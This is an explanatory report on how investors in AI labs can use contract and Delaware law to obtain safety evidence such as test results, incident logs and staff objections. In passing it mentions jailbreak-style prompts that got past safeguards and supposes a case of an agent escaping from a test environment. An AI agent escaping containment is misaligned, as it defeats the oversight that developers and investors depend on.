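The investor's case on the first limit is strongest for model testing results, because the lab has usually written them up already. The investor can argue that a report on whether a model is safe to release affects the value of its shares, and can offer to read the report on the lab's premises without taking a copy. Labs already make similar arrangements. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organizations that would assess its models and safeguards, under rules that provide for a secure on-site environment and discussions with employees.

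The company would reply that such precautions show how sensitive the material is. OpenAI's rules for assessors also cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, while the standard investment contract expressly allows a venture fund to invest in the company's competitors. Test files may contain prompts that got past the safeguards, which an attacker could use. The company would probably win the argument over raw data and test methods. It would have more trouble justifying withholding its overall conclusion, such as the risk level it assigned to a model, particularly if it normally publishes that conclusion when it releases a model.

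Incident logs are more closely connected with money. An investor can argue that a dated log shows what the company may owe and whether the same failure keeps happening. The company can object that the log may describe weaknesses it has not fixed or contain information about customers. If lawyers ran the investigation, the company may also claim privilege, which protects communications made to get legal advice. An engineer's log therefore does not become privileged merely because a lawyer read it later. A log with the technical details removed would be a reasonable compromise, but producing one might count as creating new material, which the company could refuse to do.

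Information about internal safety disagreements is the hardest for an investor to get. The investor has the best chance with formal complaints, because a company that promises to track and investigate complaints presumably keeps a record of them. Chat messages and comments on drafts fit the phrase "books of account and records" much less well. The company would also argue that staff will stop writing down their objections if investors can read them. That would be a real loss, since written objections might help prevent an accident. Asking how many staff formally objected to a release is less intrusive, but the company doesn't have to count the objections if it hasn't already. The investor may do better to ask an officer in conversation.

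An investor who signed the standard form cannot use Delaware's inspection statute if the contract fails, because they waived that right in the same agreement.

### Later-stage deals and UK contracts

Some companies agree to more than the form requires. Nixon Peabody's description of typical information rights includes "catch-all requests", which let the investor make reasonable requests for information beyond the listed documents. Section 3.1 of the October 2025 form has no such item. A catch-all would let an investor ask for a testing summary without arguing that it is an accounting record, although the company could still dispute whether the request was reasonable.

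Investors in growth-stage companies, which have a working business and are raising money to expand it, are better placed to ask for these additions. According to Nixon Peabody, companies often negotiate the timing and scope of reports, especially early-stage businesses that lack the resources for frequent reporting. A lab worth hundreds of billions of dollars can't claim to lack those resources. It can also afford an audit, which the form leaves optional partly because of the cost to young companies. But an audit tests whether the accounts are right, and it would affect safety evidence mainly by making the company justify its reserves and notes to an outsider.

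UK investors often get somewhat broader rights. DWF's *Investor information rights in venture capital transactions* (2026), a law firm's guide to UK practice, describes contracts that generally follow model documents from UK Private Capital, a trade body. Investors typically receive a budget, monthly or quarterly management accounts and annual statements, much as in the US. They may also receive other material information, such as notice of significant or threatened litigation. Under such a clause, the investor in the January example could learn of the threatened lawsuit soon after the January 20 letter, instead of looking for it in figures due in March or May.

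UK inspection rights can also go further than US ones. DWF says investors may get access to the company's bankers and auditors, or the right to have accountants prepare missing financial records at the company's expense. The US form does not require the company to create anything new. Inspection rights are particularly likely when an investor has a large stake or "specific risk concerns", which would fit an investor worried about a lab's safety.

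None of the typical UK rights is aimed at model tests or staff objections, and DWF advises companies to limit access. The difference from US contracts may be shrinking, since Morrison Foerster finds that US terms increasingly influence the UK forms. In some continental European countries, a company that must treat its shareholders equally may be unable to give one investor a safety report without offering it to all shareholders.

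### Contesting a refusal

An investor whose request is refused should ask the company to list the documents it is withholding and give a reason for each. The contract does not require the list, but a company that won't provide one may find it harder to show that it considered the request in good faith.

If the two sides cannot agree, the NVCA form offers two ways to resolve the dispute, and the parties choose one when they draft the contract. The first is arbitration before a single arbitrator with experience of corporate finance deals. Each side must hand over documents relating to the dispute, and witnesses for each side give sworn testimony before the hearing. The arbitrator must explain the decision in writing. According to a footnote, arbitration can be cheaper, faster and more confidential than going to court, but the loser cannot appeal and the arbitrator does not have to follow precedent.

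The arbitration clause does not cover intellectual property disputes in which one side seeks an urgent or non-monetary order. A lab that calls its test results trade secrets might use this exception to argue that the case belongs in court.

The second option is a lawsuit in the courts of a state the parties have named. The form waives trial by jury, so a judge would decide. Court cases are usually more public, which may give the investor some leverage, because a lab might rather show one investor a redacted report than argue in open court that the report should stay hidden.

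The form sets no penalty for wrongly refusing an inspection, but it preserves the investor's legal remedies and allows the investor to seek more than one. The most useful would be an order to perform the contract, which could require the company to open particular records or make an officer available. A judge or arbitrator could first read the disputed documents privately, then order the company to release them with redactions or only to the investor's lawyers. Because such an order would enforce the contract as written, it could not let the investor question researchers or require the company to write a new report.

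Damages would be much harder to win. The investor would have to show that the refusal caused a loss, for example that it would not have bought more shares if it had seen a particular test result. That is difficult to prove without the result. The investor could also ask for a ruling that the company broke the contract, which might help the investor with its next request.

Delay favors the company. An investor who first notices an unusual legal cost in May could spend the summer exchanging letters and wait months more for a ruling, by which time the lab may have replaced the model. The form also lets the parties choose whether each side pays its own costs or the loser pays the winner's legal fees. Under the second option, an investor who loses the argument about confidentiality would pay for both sides' lawyers.

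## Who holds these rights and how they are lost

Whether an investor qualifies for reporting and inspection rights usually depends on the size of its stake, but the NVCA form also lets a lab exclude some large investors because of their other holdings or where they come from. An investor that qualifies can still lose its rights later, sometimes through a vote of the other investors.

### The share threshold

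The parties negotiate how many shares an investor must hold to be a Major Investor. According to a footnote, the number should be high enough to spare the company burdensome disclosure but low enough that investors get information "if they really need it".

An investor can count its affiliates' shares toward the threshold for information rights. Affiliates include companies under common control and funds that share a management company or investment adviser. If one firm runs three funds with 2 million shares each, the funds together meet a threshold of 5 million shares. They can then decide which fund uses the rights.

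Whether an investor meets the threshold also depends on the kind of shares it holds. Preferred shares count, but common stock bought from employees counts only if the parties keep an optional phrase in the definition, so an investor that built a large stake that way might not qualify. When an existing investor sells shares, a separate clause passes the rights to a buyer outside the seller's family or group only if the buyer holds enough shares after the sale and agrees in writing to the contract's terms.

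Because the threshold is a number of shares rather than a percentage, an investor does not fall below it when a new funding round dilutes their stake. An investor with 5 million of a lab's 100 million shares owns 5%. If the lab issues another 100 million, the investor owns 2.5% but still has 5 million shares.

An investor below the threshold can ask once a quarter for a count of the company's shares and options, which the company must send within 15 days. The investor gets no accounts or budget and cannot inspect anything.

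### Investors in rival labs

A lab can also deny these rights to a Competitor, which the form defines as anyone engaged, directly or indirectly, in a business that the parties describe in a blank space. The description "training large language models" would cover a fairly small group of companies, while "artificial intelligence" could cover most of the technology industry.

Financial investors get an exception if they and their affiliates hold less than 20% of any rival's equity and have no right to name a director of any rival. A venture firm with 12% of a rival lab and no board rights there qualifies. If a sister fund owns another 9% of the same rival, the group holds 21% and does not qualify. A firm with 1% of the rival and the right to fill a board seat does not qualify either, even if it has left the seat empty.

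A firm that falls outside the exception is not automatically a Competitor. The lab would still need to show that the firm takes part in the rival's business, at least indirectly. A firm with a passive 21% stake could reasonably dispute that, but a firm whose partner sits on the rival's board would find it harder to do so.

The exception does not cover operating companies, so a cloud provider that trains its own models cannot use it, however small its stakes in other labs. According to a footnote, most large venture funds expect the contract to exempt them by name from the definition, but companies should be careful with strategic investors that may be actual competitors.

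The two clauses also apply the test differently. The company need not send scheduled reports to an investor that is in fact a Competitor, but it can refuse inspection if its board has reasonably determined that the investor is one. An investor could therefore lose inspection access even if a court would have decided otherwise. The parties can leave out either exclusion.

The form separately permits venture funds to back competitors. This protects a fund from being sued over the investment, but the fund can still lose its information rights if it counts as a Competitor. OpenAI has set its own condition for investors who back rivals.

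### Public bodies and pooled vehicles

A journalist or a rival might use a public records law to get the lab's documents from an investor such as a state pension fund or public university. The form has an optional term for such investors, "FOIA Party", named after the federal Freedom of Information Act. It covers anyone the board reasonably believes may have to disclose the company's information under such a law.

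Under the form, a Major Investor can share its right to buy new stock with its affiliates and backers, and a FOIA Party that buys stock this way gets no reporting or inspection rights. But the reporting and inspection clauses do not themselves exclude FOIA Parties. A pension fund that invested directly could argue that it keeps its rights, unless the lab had negotiated an exclusion.

Many smaller investors invest through a pooled vehicle, such as a fund that buys shares in a single lab. Suppose 400 people each put $50,000 into a vehicle, which buys $20 million of stock and signs the investors' rights agreement. If the vehicle meets the threshold, its manager receives the accounts and can question the lab's officers. The 400 members have no contract with the lab, and the form agreement gives no rights to anyone who isn't a party to it. They can demand only what their own agreement with the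 manager promises.

Under the form, the manager may pass confidential information to members in the ordinary course of business if it tells them to keep it secret, but it doesn't have to pass on anything. The vehicle also waives Delaware's statutory inspection right on behalf of the people who ultimately own the shares. If the vehicle bought into another vehicle instead of the lab, even its manager has no contract to rely on.

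### Foreign investors

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of government agencies, can review some foreign investments for national security risks even when the investor gains no control. An investment can come under review if it gives the investor access to "material nonpublic technical information", a board seat or the right to appoint a board observer. Foreign investors that want to avoid a review may give up these rights. The NVCA form has an optional section for this purpose, which bars the company from giving them such information regardless of the reporting and inspection clauses.

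A US fund can also count as foreign under the form if a foreign person would gain one of these rights through the fund's investment. For example, a California fund would have to be careful before letting a foreign partner see technical papers.

31 CFR 800.232, which FindLaw reproduces in full, defines "material nonpublic technical information" in two parts. The first covers nonpublic knowledge of the design, location or operation of certain critical infrastructure, including its security weaknesses. The second covers nonpublic information, such as a method, needed to design, test or make a critical technology. Financial information about a company's performance does not count, so this rule does not stop a foreign investor from receiving the accounts.

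The second part matters only if the lab develops a critical technology. The list in eCFR's *§ 800.215 Critical technologies* includes military equipment, nuclear materials, dangerous biological agents and certain "emerging and foundational technologies" under export control. Whether a model qualifies therefore depends partly on export rules, which the government can change. Under one optional clause in the form, foreign investors accept reduced rights if the company's products become critical technologies.

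The best argument that model testing results fall outside the definition comes from an example in the regulation. In the example, a foreign fund is to be notified when a company finishes a prototype of a critical technology, and the notice does not meet the definition because it contains no technical details. A statement that a model has crossed a danger threshold, or has refused a certain share of harmful requests, looks similar, and nobody needs that information to build or test a model.

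The argument for counting test results is stronger when the investor wants the full files. The definition mentions information necessary to "test" a critical technology, and the files may contain the prompts, scoring rules and techniques that staff used to draw out the model's abilities. A log from a hacking test might also describe an unknown flaw in a pipeline's control system. Such a log could fall under the first part of the definition even if the model is not a critical technology.

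A bare result is therefore probably safe to share, but a full test file probably isn't if the model is a critical technology. Whether an incident log is safe depends on how much technical detail it contains. A researcher's objection that the tests were rushed would usually be safe.

The lab decides first, though, and has good reason to be cautious because a mistake could trigger a federal review. According to a footnote in the form, the term is unclear, and it may be better in some cases to limit foreign investors to financial information. An investor that accepts this limit has no contractual right to any safety evidence.

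### Changing the contract by majority vote

Investors that pass these checks can still lose their rights if the company and enough of the other large investors agree to change the contract. Under the form, the company can amend, waive or end the reporting and inspection clauses for everyone if investors who hold a majority of the Major Investors' shares consent. The parties can choose a different proportion.

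Suppose the Major Investors hold 100 million shares between them. Two of them, with 40 million and 15 million, agree with the company to raise the threshold from 5 million to 10 million. Their 55 million shares are enough to approve the change, and a fund with 6 million loses its rights without voting. The company must promptly notify the fund in writing, but the change is valid even if it doesn't. The two large investors keep their contractual rights, though they may hardly need them if they also have directors on the board.

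The form does not allow a change to affect an investor without its consent unless the change applies to all investors "in the same fashion". The fund's one possible objection is that a threshold chosen to exclude it fails that test. The company would answer that the same number applies to everybody, and could add that the form lets the majority change these particular clauses without anyone else's consent. The company probably has the better argument.

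A fund can protect itself by having the contract name it as a Major Investor. Under the form, nobody can amend a provision that names a specific investor without that investor's consent.

### KT4 Partners v. Palantir

The best-known dispute over such a change involved Palantir, a data-analysis company that was private at the time. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's opinion in *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies, Inc* (Slights, 2018), Marc Abramowitz first invested $100,000 in Palantir around 2003 through his company KT4. KT4 eventually held 5,696,977 shares, which Abramowitz valued at $60 million or more. He visited Palantir at least a dozen times and met its chief executive, Alex Karp, on almost every visit. He made no formal requests for information in those years, presumably because he didn't need to.

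The relationship broke down in the summer of 2015, when Karp accused Abramowitz of stealing Palantir's intellectual property. KT4's contractual position had also weakened. Its agreements of 2006 and 2008 set the Major Investor threshold at 500,000 shares, but in July 2015 Palantir and other investors raised it to 5 million without involving KT4. KT4 still qualified, with about 700,000 shares to spare. The dispute then moved quickly:

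- On August 16, 2016, KT4 asked for five years of annual accounts, recent financial statements and the 2017 budget, along with an inspection of Palantir's records and a meeting with four senior officers.
- On August 21, Palantir replied that it was reviewing the request and would respond soon. KT4 repeated the request on August 30.
- On September 1, Palantir amended the agreement to raise the threshold to 10 million shares, which left KT4 about 4.3 million short. The same day, it sued in California over the alleged theft of trade secrets.
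- On September 20, KT4 demanded records under section 220. Palantir refused eight days later.

Palantir made two other changes on September 1. It could now refuse a request that it and enough of the Major Investors considered improper or in bad faith, and it could withhold anything it "reasonably considers to be a trade secret or similar confidential information". Palantir had to amend its contract to get the second power, but today's NVCA form gives a company a very similar one from the start.

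KT4 sued under the statute, section 220, rather than the contract. To investigate possible wrongdoing, a stockholder needs only a "credible basis", meaning some evidence that wrongdoing may have occurred. In February 2018 the Court of Chancery decided that KT4 had met this standard on three matters: Palantir's failure to hold annual stockholder meetings, the September 2016 amendments, and possible breaches of investors' rights to buy or sell shares.

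Palantir said it had changed the agreement to keep confidential information from Abramowitz. Slights was not persuaded, because Palantir could have refused the sensitive requests and answered the others. Instead it led KT4 to believe it was considering the request and then "pulled the rug out". But the court did not decide whether the amendments were valid. Palantir's contract let the majority make changes retroactively and without notice, and the court left a defense based on that term for a later case.

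The court rejected several of KT4's other aims. KT4 could not investigate the collapse of its attempt to sell its shares, because that was a personal grievance and not a stockholder's concern. It also could not get records to value its stake, because it had left that purpose out of its written demand.

KT4 won access to Palantir's audited annual accounts, its list of stockholders and other formal records, but not to emails about the amendments. Potter Anderson's *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc* recounts that the Court of Chancery limited KT4 to board-level documents about the amendments. Palantir conceded on appeal that no such documents existed, so the order would have left KT4 with nothing from the board on the change that had ended its rights.

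In January 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously granted KT4 the emails, according to A&O Shearman's *Delaware Supreme Court Grants Stockholder’s Section 220 Demand As To Certain Email* (2019). KT4 had shown that Palantir neglected corporate formalities and handled the amendments by email. Strine (2019) wrote for the court in *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc* that a company "cannot use its own choice of medium to keep shareholders in the dark". Under the ruling, however, a company that records its decisions in minutes, resolutions and official letters can usually satisfy a stockholder with those alone.

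The Supreme Court also relaxed a restriction on where KT4 could use the records. The lower court had allowed their use only in lawsuits in the Court of Chancery. The Supreme Court let KT4 use them in a suit in another Delaware court, and outside the state if a defendant would not accept Delaware's jurisdiction.

KT4 still did not learn everything about the amendments. It asked for Palantir's privileged legal communications under an exception that sometimes lets stockholders see them for good cause. In its *Appellant’s Reply Brief* (2021), KT4 complained that Palantir's witnesses could not remember details of the amendments and cited privilege when asked about their purpose. The Court of Chancery refused the request. The Delaware Supreme Court upheld that decision in *KT4 Partners LLC v. Palantir Technologies Inc* (2021), issued that September, more than five years after KT4's first letter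 and almost a year after Palantir became a listed company.

KT4 Partners used the documents from the inspection to sue Palantir and its founders over share sales, and 14 of the complaint's 18 exhibits came from Palantir's own files. KT4 had withdrawn its contractual request when it learned of the amendments, so the inspection case never tested whether Palantir could defeat a pending request by changing the contract.

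The result is of limited help to investors in AI labs. KT4 won because it still had its rights under section 220, which investors give up when they sign the current NVCA form. Delaware also narrowed section 220 in 2025. And KT4 was looking for evidence of corporate misconduct, whereas an investor in an AI lab may want to know how a model performed in a safety test.

### Suspension and termination

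Rights can also lapse without a dispute. The form lets the company stop sending scheduled documents while it prepares a public offering, but it does not suspend the inspection right. An investor could still ask to see records and question officers, though the company would probably refuse anything its securities lawyers thought risky.

An IPO ends both rights for good, so an Anthropic investor whose contract followed the form would keep them only until the company listed. Rights under the form also end if a company gains so many stockholders that it has to start reporting to the SEC, even if it hasn't sold shares to the public. An investor under US sanctions loses its rights for as long as the sanctions last.

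A sale of the company can also end these rights if the parties include an optional clause. Under that clause, the inspection right ends in every sale, but the right to financial reports survives if investors receive shares in another private company that does not offer them comparable reports. An investor could therefore keep receiving accounts after a merger but lose the chance to ask about an AI model.

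### What an investor may do with what it learns

The form's confidentiality clause restricts disclosure and use. An investor may use confidential information only to monitor its investment in the company or make decisions about that investment. After reading a worrying test result, the investor could sell its shares or refuse to join the next funding round, but it could not use the result to question another lab it has invested in or to campaign for a new law.

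The investor may share the information with a few groups:

- It can consult lawyers, accountants and other professionals when it needs their help to monitor the investment. A safety researcher hired to interpret test results should qualify as a consultant.
- It can inform affiliates, partners and members in the ordinary course of business if it tells them to keep the information secret.
- It can show the information to a possible buyer of its shares who agrees to the same restrictions.

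Fellow investors are not on the list of permitted recipients unless they are affiliates or possible buyers. An investor that finds a serious problem in an incident log therefore cannot freely share it with the other Major Investors, even though they have made the same promise of confidentiality. This restriction makes it harder to organize the large holders whose votes control the contract.

The investor can always raise the problem with the lab, because telling a company what is in its own records does not disclose anything. The investor could write to the chief executive and ask for the letter to be shared with the board. This is the safest way to give a warning, and it might be enough if the directors have not seen the evidence. But it does not help if they have already seen it and decided to go ahead.

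Using confidential information to warn customers or the press would normally break the contract. The confidentiality clause does not cover information that is already public, or that the investor worked out independently or properly obtained from someone else. An investor could therefore discuss a published system card, but not compare it in public with the unpublished results behind it. It could also announce that it had sold its shares, as long as it didn't reveal the test result that made it sell.

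It is less clear whether an investor may share information with a government agency. The clause allows disclosure when a law, court order or subpoena requires it, as long as the investor promptly notifies the company and tries to limit what it reveals. That exception does not cover a voluntary warning. An SEC rule does prevent companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop individuals from reporting possible securities violations to the SEC. The rule could protect someone who reports that a lab lied to investors about its test results, but not someone who reports a dangerous model that the lab described honestly. A court might refuse on public policy grounds to punish an investor for reporting a crime or an immediate threat to life, but the investor would have to make the report before knowing how the court would rule.

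The duty of confidentiality also lasts longer than the rights. The form's termination clause ends the reporting, inspection and observer rights but does not cover confidentiality, which has no expiry date. An investor that loses access through an amendment or a listing must still keep confidential what it learned before.

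## Board seats, observers and vetoes

An investor that takes part in a company's decisions can learn much more than one that relies on the standard reporting and inspection clauses. A director has the widest access, followed by a board observer and then a stockholder whose consent the company needs.

### What a director can examine

Section 220(d) of Delaware's corporate law lets any director examine the list of stockholders, the company's formal books and "other corporate records", as long as the request relates to the director's role on the board. The section is in the same subchapter of the Delaware Code as *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*.

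For safety evidence, the most important part of a director's inspection right is access to "other corporate records". When a stockholder sues for access, the court can rarely order a company to produce more than a short list of formal documents, but that limit does not apply to directors. The statute doesn't define "other corporate records", but the ordinary meaning would include raw test results, a dated incident log and a researcher's written objection to a release, even if nobody has sent them to the board.

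If a company refuses to let a director inspect its records, the director can ask the Delaware Court of Chancery for an order, and the company has to prove the director's purpose is improper. Wanting to know whether a model is safe to release should be easy to defend, because directors are supposed to oversee the company's main risks. The company would have a better case against a director who wanted its test methods for a rival lab that the director's fund also backed. The court can attach conditions, so a lab might persuade it to let the director read the most dangerous material only on the lab's premises.

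A director of a parent company may have more trouble getting records that only a subsidiary holds. The statute expressly extends stockholders' inspection rights to some subsidiaries' records, but section 220(d) does not mention subsidiaries.

Investors who signed NVCA's standard contract can still benefit from section 220(d). The contract's waiver of statutory inspection rights applies to an investor only "in such Investor's capacity as a stockholder", so it does not bind a director the investor named.

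Directors who have a right to inspect company records still have to know what to ask for. A venture capitalist who sits on several boards may never hear that an agent escaped from a test environment. Asking for every incident entry from a given month would help, but the right covers existing records, so staff probably don't have to write an explanation of the entries.

### When a director may tell the fund

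The inspection right belongs to the director, so the investor benefits only if the director can pass on what they learn. Two decisions by the Delaware judge J. Travis Laster suggest that directors usually can.

*Kalisman v. Friedman* (2013) involved a director of a public company who was also a principal of a hedge fund that owned 14% of it. Kalisman had fallen out with the rest of the board and demanded information, including the company's legal advice. According to Wachtell Lipton's *Delaware Court of Chancery Guidance for Dealing with Dissident Directors* (2013), the court called a director's right to information "essentially unfettered in nature" and held that companies can't choose which directors receive what. It also treated Kalisman as a joint client of the company's lawyers, so the company could not use attorney-client privilege to keep their advice from him.

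Laster went further in one sentence of the decision, writing that when everyone understands that a director represents a stockholder, "the stockholder is generally entitled to the same information as the director". *Must Designated Directors Keep A Secret?* (2013) noted that this seemed to conflict with a 1993 ruling by the same court. Kirkland & Ellis (2016) read the case more cautiously, as a default rule that the director may share information with the fund unless something prohibits it. On that reading, the fund cannot make the company send it the documents directly.

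Laster (2023), in *Hyde Park Venture Partners Fund III, L.P. v. FairXchange, LLC*, applied the same approach to venture capital. FairXchange (FairX) ran a futures exchange and had three directors. Preferred stockholders had chosen one of them, Ira Weiss, a partner in a venture firm whose funds owned about 15% of the company. After the crypto exchange Coinbase bought FairX, the funds asked a court to value their shares, and FairX refused to produce legal communications from Weiss's time on the board.

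The funds won. Laster reasoned that Weiss, who also managed the funds, could not avoid sharing what he knew with them, because a human "has only one brain". Investors often name directors to monitor a company, so Delaware law presumes that such a director can share information with the investor. FairX therefore could not claim that the communications were confidential from the funds.

That ruling concerned privileged documents in a lawsuit and does not give funds a general right to demand test results. But it gives a venture partner on a lab's board good grounds for discussing a worrying result with colleagues at the fund. Directors can be liable if they use the information, or let the fund use it, for an improper purpose. Sharing a result to help the fund decide how to vote should be safe, but helping the fund sell shares to a buyer who doesn't know about the result would not be, and could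 amount to securities fraud.

The presumption also requires that the director represent the investor. A retired scientist elected for expertise by the preferred stockholders may not represent any particular fund. The directors elected by Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust don't represent one either.

### How a company can shut a director out

Laster listed three ways for a company to change these default rules. It can agree with the director and the investor to restrict information sharing, for example in a confidentiality agreement. The board can form a committee without the director, and that committee can consult its own lawyers in confidence. And once the director knows that their interests conflict with the company's on a matter, the company can withhold its legal advice on that matter.

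Committees are especially important at a lab because a safety committee may receive reports that the full board never sees. According to Baker Donelson's *NVCA Revises Model Forms Post-Moelis Ruling*, an optional charter clause in NVCA's 2024 revisions lets any director elected by preferred stockholders join any committee, unless the committee's sole purpose is to consider a matter on which that director has a conflict of interest. A lab with this clause would find it hard to keep a director off a permanent safety committee just because the director's fund owned part of a rival. Without the clause, an excluded director could still request the committee's records under section 220(d), though perhaps not the legal advice it received.

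Stockholders can also remove the director. Weiss opposed the Coinbase deal, and on December 7, 2021, he formally asked for the documents behind it. The next day, holders of a majority of the preferred stock voted him off the board. FairX then told him that his request was "no longer relevant".

NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, lets holders of a majority of the shares that elect a director remove that director without cause. An investor with a smaller stake can protect its seat by having the other holders promise, in the voting agreement, not to remove its nominee without its consent. Morgan Lewis' *What's New in the NVCA Model Legal Documents and What's Next* (2024) describes new default wording in the voting agreement under which the right to name a director does not automatically pass to a buyer of the investor's shares.

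### Board observers

An investor that can't get a board seat, or doesn't want the legal duties of one, may negotiate the right to send an observer. Microsoft had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024. An optional clause in NVCA's investors' rights agreement (section 3.3) lets the observer attend all board meetings and receive the notices, minutes, consents and other materials that the company gives the board. The parties can also require the company to send these promptly after the directors get them, since they might otherwise arrive after the meeting.

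If a lab gives its board a report on a model's risks or a briefing on an incident, the observer should in principle receive it. But the clause does not mention committees, so an observer could miss a report that goes only to a safety committee. Observers also have no equivalent of section 220(d), so an observer who reads a one-page summary of a test cannot demand the data behind it.

The company can withhold papers or exclude the observer from a meeting on several grounds:

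- Access would be reasonably likely to harm the company's attorney-client privilege.
- It would be reasonably likely to disclose trade secrets or highly confidential information.
- It would be reasonably likely to cause competitive harm or put the company at a competitive disadvantage.
- That part of the meeting relates solely to a subject on which the investor or observer may have a conflict of interest.
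- The investor or observer is a Competitor, if the parties include this optional ground.

A lab could cite attorney-client privilege, trade secrets or competitive harm to keep an observer out of most detailed safety discussions. After a serious incident, lawyers would probably brief the board, and the observer would have to leave to protect privilege. Test files may reveal trade secrets. A frank account of a model's failures could help a rival win customers, which the lab could call competitive harm.

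The observer's best reply is that harm must be reasonably likely, not just possible. News that a model has crossed a danger threshold reveals no trade secret, especially if the lab plans to publish it. The lab can usually redact a report instead of withholding all of it, and the clause lets it exclude the observer from only part of a meeting. An observer who has to leave for ten minutes of legal advice could reasonably ask to return when the board discusses what the engineers are changing.

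Even a redacted document can be useful. If the minutes contain a blank passage under the heading "model evaluation", the investor knows that the board discussed the subject and when, and can ask an officer about it.

Observers must keep what they learn confidential, and the form does not specify whether they can share it with colleagues at the fund. Sharing it seems to be the purpose of sending a representative, but a careful investor would write that permission into the clause. The right is otherwise fairly secure while the investor keeps enough shares, because the clause names the investor and other investors cannot vote to remove the right without its consent.

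### Management rights letters

Some investors get their observer rights from a management rights letter, an agreement between the company and a single fund. These letters exist mainly because of pension law. Gesmer lists them among the documents that supplement the main NVCA forms.

The Employee Retirement Income Security Act (ERISA) governs US private-sector pension plans. If these plans hold 25% or more of any class of a fund's equity, the law can treat the fund's investments as pension assets. The fund's managers would then owe strict duties to the pension plans and face restrictions on their fees and on deals with related parties.

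A fund can avoid this by qualifying as a venture capital operating company. In general, at least half of its assets, measured at cost, must be invested in operating companies where it has management rights, and it must use those rights in at least one company each year. Management rights are contractual rights to participate substantially in running a company, or to influence how others run it. The fund must hold them itself, not just as part of a group of investors, so it asks for its own letter even when the main agreement already gives it inspection rights.

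A typical management rights letter lets a fund advise management on important business issues, meet with it regularly and inspect the company's books and facilities. If the fund has no director on the board, the letter may also let it receive board papers and address the board. The company can usually withhold privileged or highly confidential information.

The right to consult management may be the most useful addition for an investor interested in safety. The investor could ask to discuss how the lab decides that a model is ready for release, without first arguing over whether a test report counts as a record. Management must hear the investor's advice but need not follow it or produce documents to support its answers.

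A lab has a practical reason to sign the letter, because a fund with pension money may be unable to invest without it. A technology company or a sovereign wealth fund can ask for similar terms but usually can't give ERISA as the reason.

### Protective provisions

The charter's protective provisions let preferred stockholders block certain decisions. The table lists the provisions in the September 2023 version of NVCA's model charter, several of which are optional. For some decisions, the company can get approval from the board instead, and the parties can require that approval to include a majority of the directors elected by preferred stockholders.

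| Decision that needs consent | Can the board approve it instead? |
|---|---|
| Closing, selling or merging the company, or changing its legal form | No |
| Changing the charter or bylaws, or only changes that harm preferred stock | No |
| Issuing new stock, with an optional exception for stock that ranks below the existing preferred | No |
| Changing the number of shares the company may issue | No |
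| Issuing digital tokens or cryptocurrency | Yes |
| Paying dividends or buying back shares, with some exceptions | Yes, if the parties choose this option |
| Creating or enlarging an employee stock plan | Yes |
| Borrowing, usually above a set amount | Yes, if the parties choose this option |
| Creating a partly owned subsidiary, or selling a subsidiary's stock or most of its assets | No |
| Changing the size of the board or directors' voting power | No |

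NVCA updated the charter in October 2025, and each company can negotiate its own list. An investor should therefore read the lab's own charter.

Consent must come from holders of a set proportion of the preferred stock. If that proportion is a majority, an investor with 10% of the preferred cannot block a decision alone. Holders of at least another 40% would also have to refuse.

The charter also has optional wording that makes any unapproved action void. NVCA explains that the wording responds to a 2010 case in which a company issued promissory notes in breach of an investor's consent right. The court let the notes stand because it thought money would be an adequate remedy. Under the optional wording, if a lab issued new stock in breach of a veto, the shares could be invalid, which would worry investors about to pay billions of dollars for them.

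### Decisions that need an investor's director

Investors sometimes negotiate a second list, of decisions that need a vote in favor from at least one of their directors. Startup Company Lawyer's *What are protective provisions* (2007) reproduced an early version from NVCA's sample term sheet. The law firm Mintz gives four typical examples:

- borrowing money
- hiring or firing executive officers
- entering new lines of business
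- selling important technology or intellectual property

Similar clauses can cover insurance for directors and officers, agreements with key employees and the schedule on which employees earn their stock.

The October 2025 investors' rights agreement has no list of decisions that need investor directors' approval, so an investor that wants one has to ask for it. The charter is the safest place to put it. Mintz explains that under Delaware law only the charter can give some directors more voting power than others, so a court might not enforce a list that appears only in a contract.

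According to NVCA's notes, a stockholder can generally use its veto in its own financial interest, while a director owes duties to the company and all its stockholders. A fund could refuse to approve new stock until the lab answered its questions about safety. But if the company needed a loan, the fund's partner on the board could not block it just to get documents for the fund. The partner could properly ask to see an incident report before voting on the loan if the incident might affect the company's ability to repay.

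### Votes on training, testing and release

None of these standard items directly covers training, testing or releasing a model, but a few are close enough that an investor could try to argue they apply.

Releasing a stronger model is not a new line of business for a lab that already sells access to AI models. Using its models to design and sell drugs might be, but even then the director would be voting on the drug business, not on whether the model had passed its tests.

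The item on selling technology also fits poorly, because a lab keeps its technology when it sells access to a model. It fits better when a lab publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, because anyone could then run a copy and the lab could not undo the release. A clause limited to sales probably wouldn't cover a free release, but one that also covered unusual licenses might.

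A veto over borrowing is more promising when a lab needs debt to pay for the chips in its next training run. Before approving the loan, investors could ask what the lab plans to train and what precautions it will take. Their approval would cover only the loan, though, so a lab that paid with revenue or money from an earlier round would not need to ask them.

A board vote on firing an executive could reveal an internal safety disagreement. If the head of safety is an executive officer and the board is voting on their dismissal, the investors' director could ask whether it followed an objection to a release, and request the correspondence. Most researchers who might object are too junior for their dismissal to require a board vote.

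Investors could negotiate a direct veto over releases, but a foreign investor's veto could trigger a CFIUS review if the lab's model counted as a critical technology. In NVCA's investors' rights agreement, the rights that can trigger such a review include involvement, other than by voting shares, in "substantive decisionmaking" about the use, development or release of a critical technology.

### What a company must disclose when it seeks consent

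When directors ask stockholders to vote or sign a written consent, Delaware law requires them to disclose all material information within the board's control. A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable stockholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The duty applies whether or not the stockholder is a Major Investor.

A new round of preferred stock will normally trigger the duty to disclose. Under NVCA's model charter, the board cannot create a new series by itself, so stockholders must approve a charter amendment. The preferred stockholders must usually also consent under the protective provisions. A company might argue that those provisions are purely contractual and that it owes no special disclosure to the holders who use them, but that argument is weaker when the company is asking the same holders to vote on the charter.

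The duty does not guarantee that every investor hears in time, because a company can collect signatures from as many holders as it needs and notify the others afterwards. FairX's board approved the Coinbase merger on January 11, 2022. The documents the company later sent to the Hyde Park funds were dated January 25 and included a notice that stockholders had already acted by written consent. The merger closed a week after that date.

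A Major Investor's right to buy into a new round gives it very little information. Under NVCA's form, the company's notice states the number of shares, the price and the terms, and the investor has 20 days to decide. The notice need not describe the state of the business.

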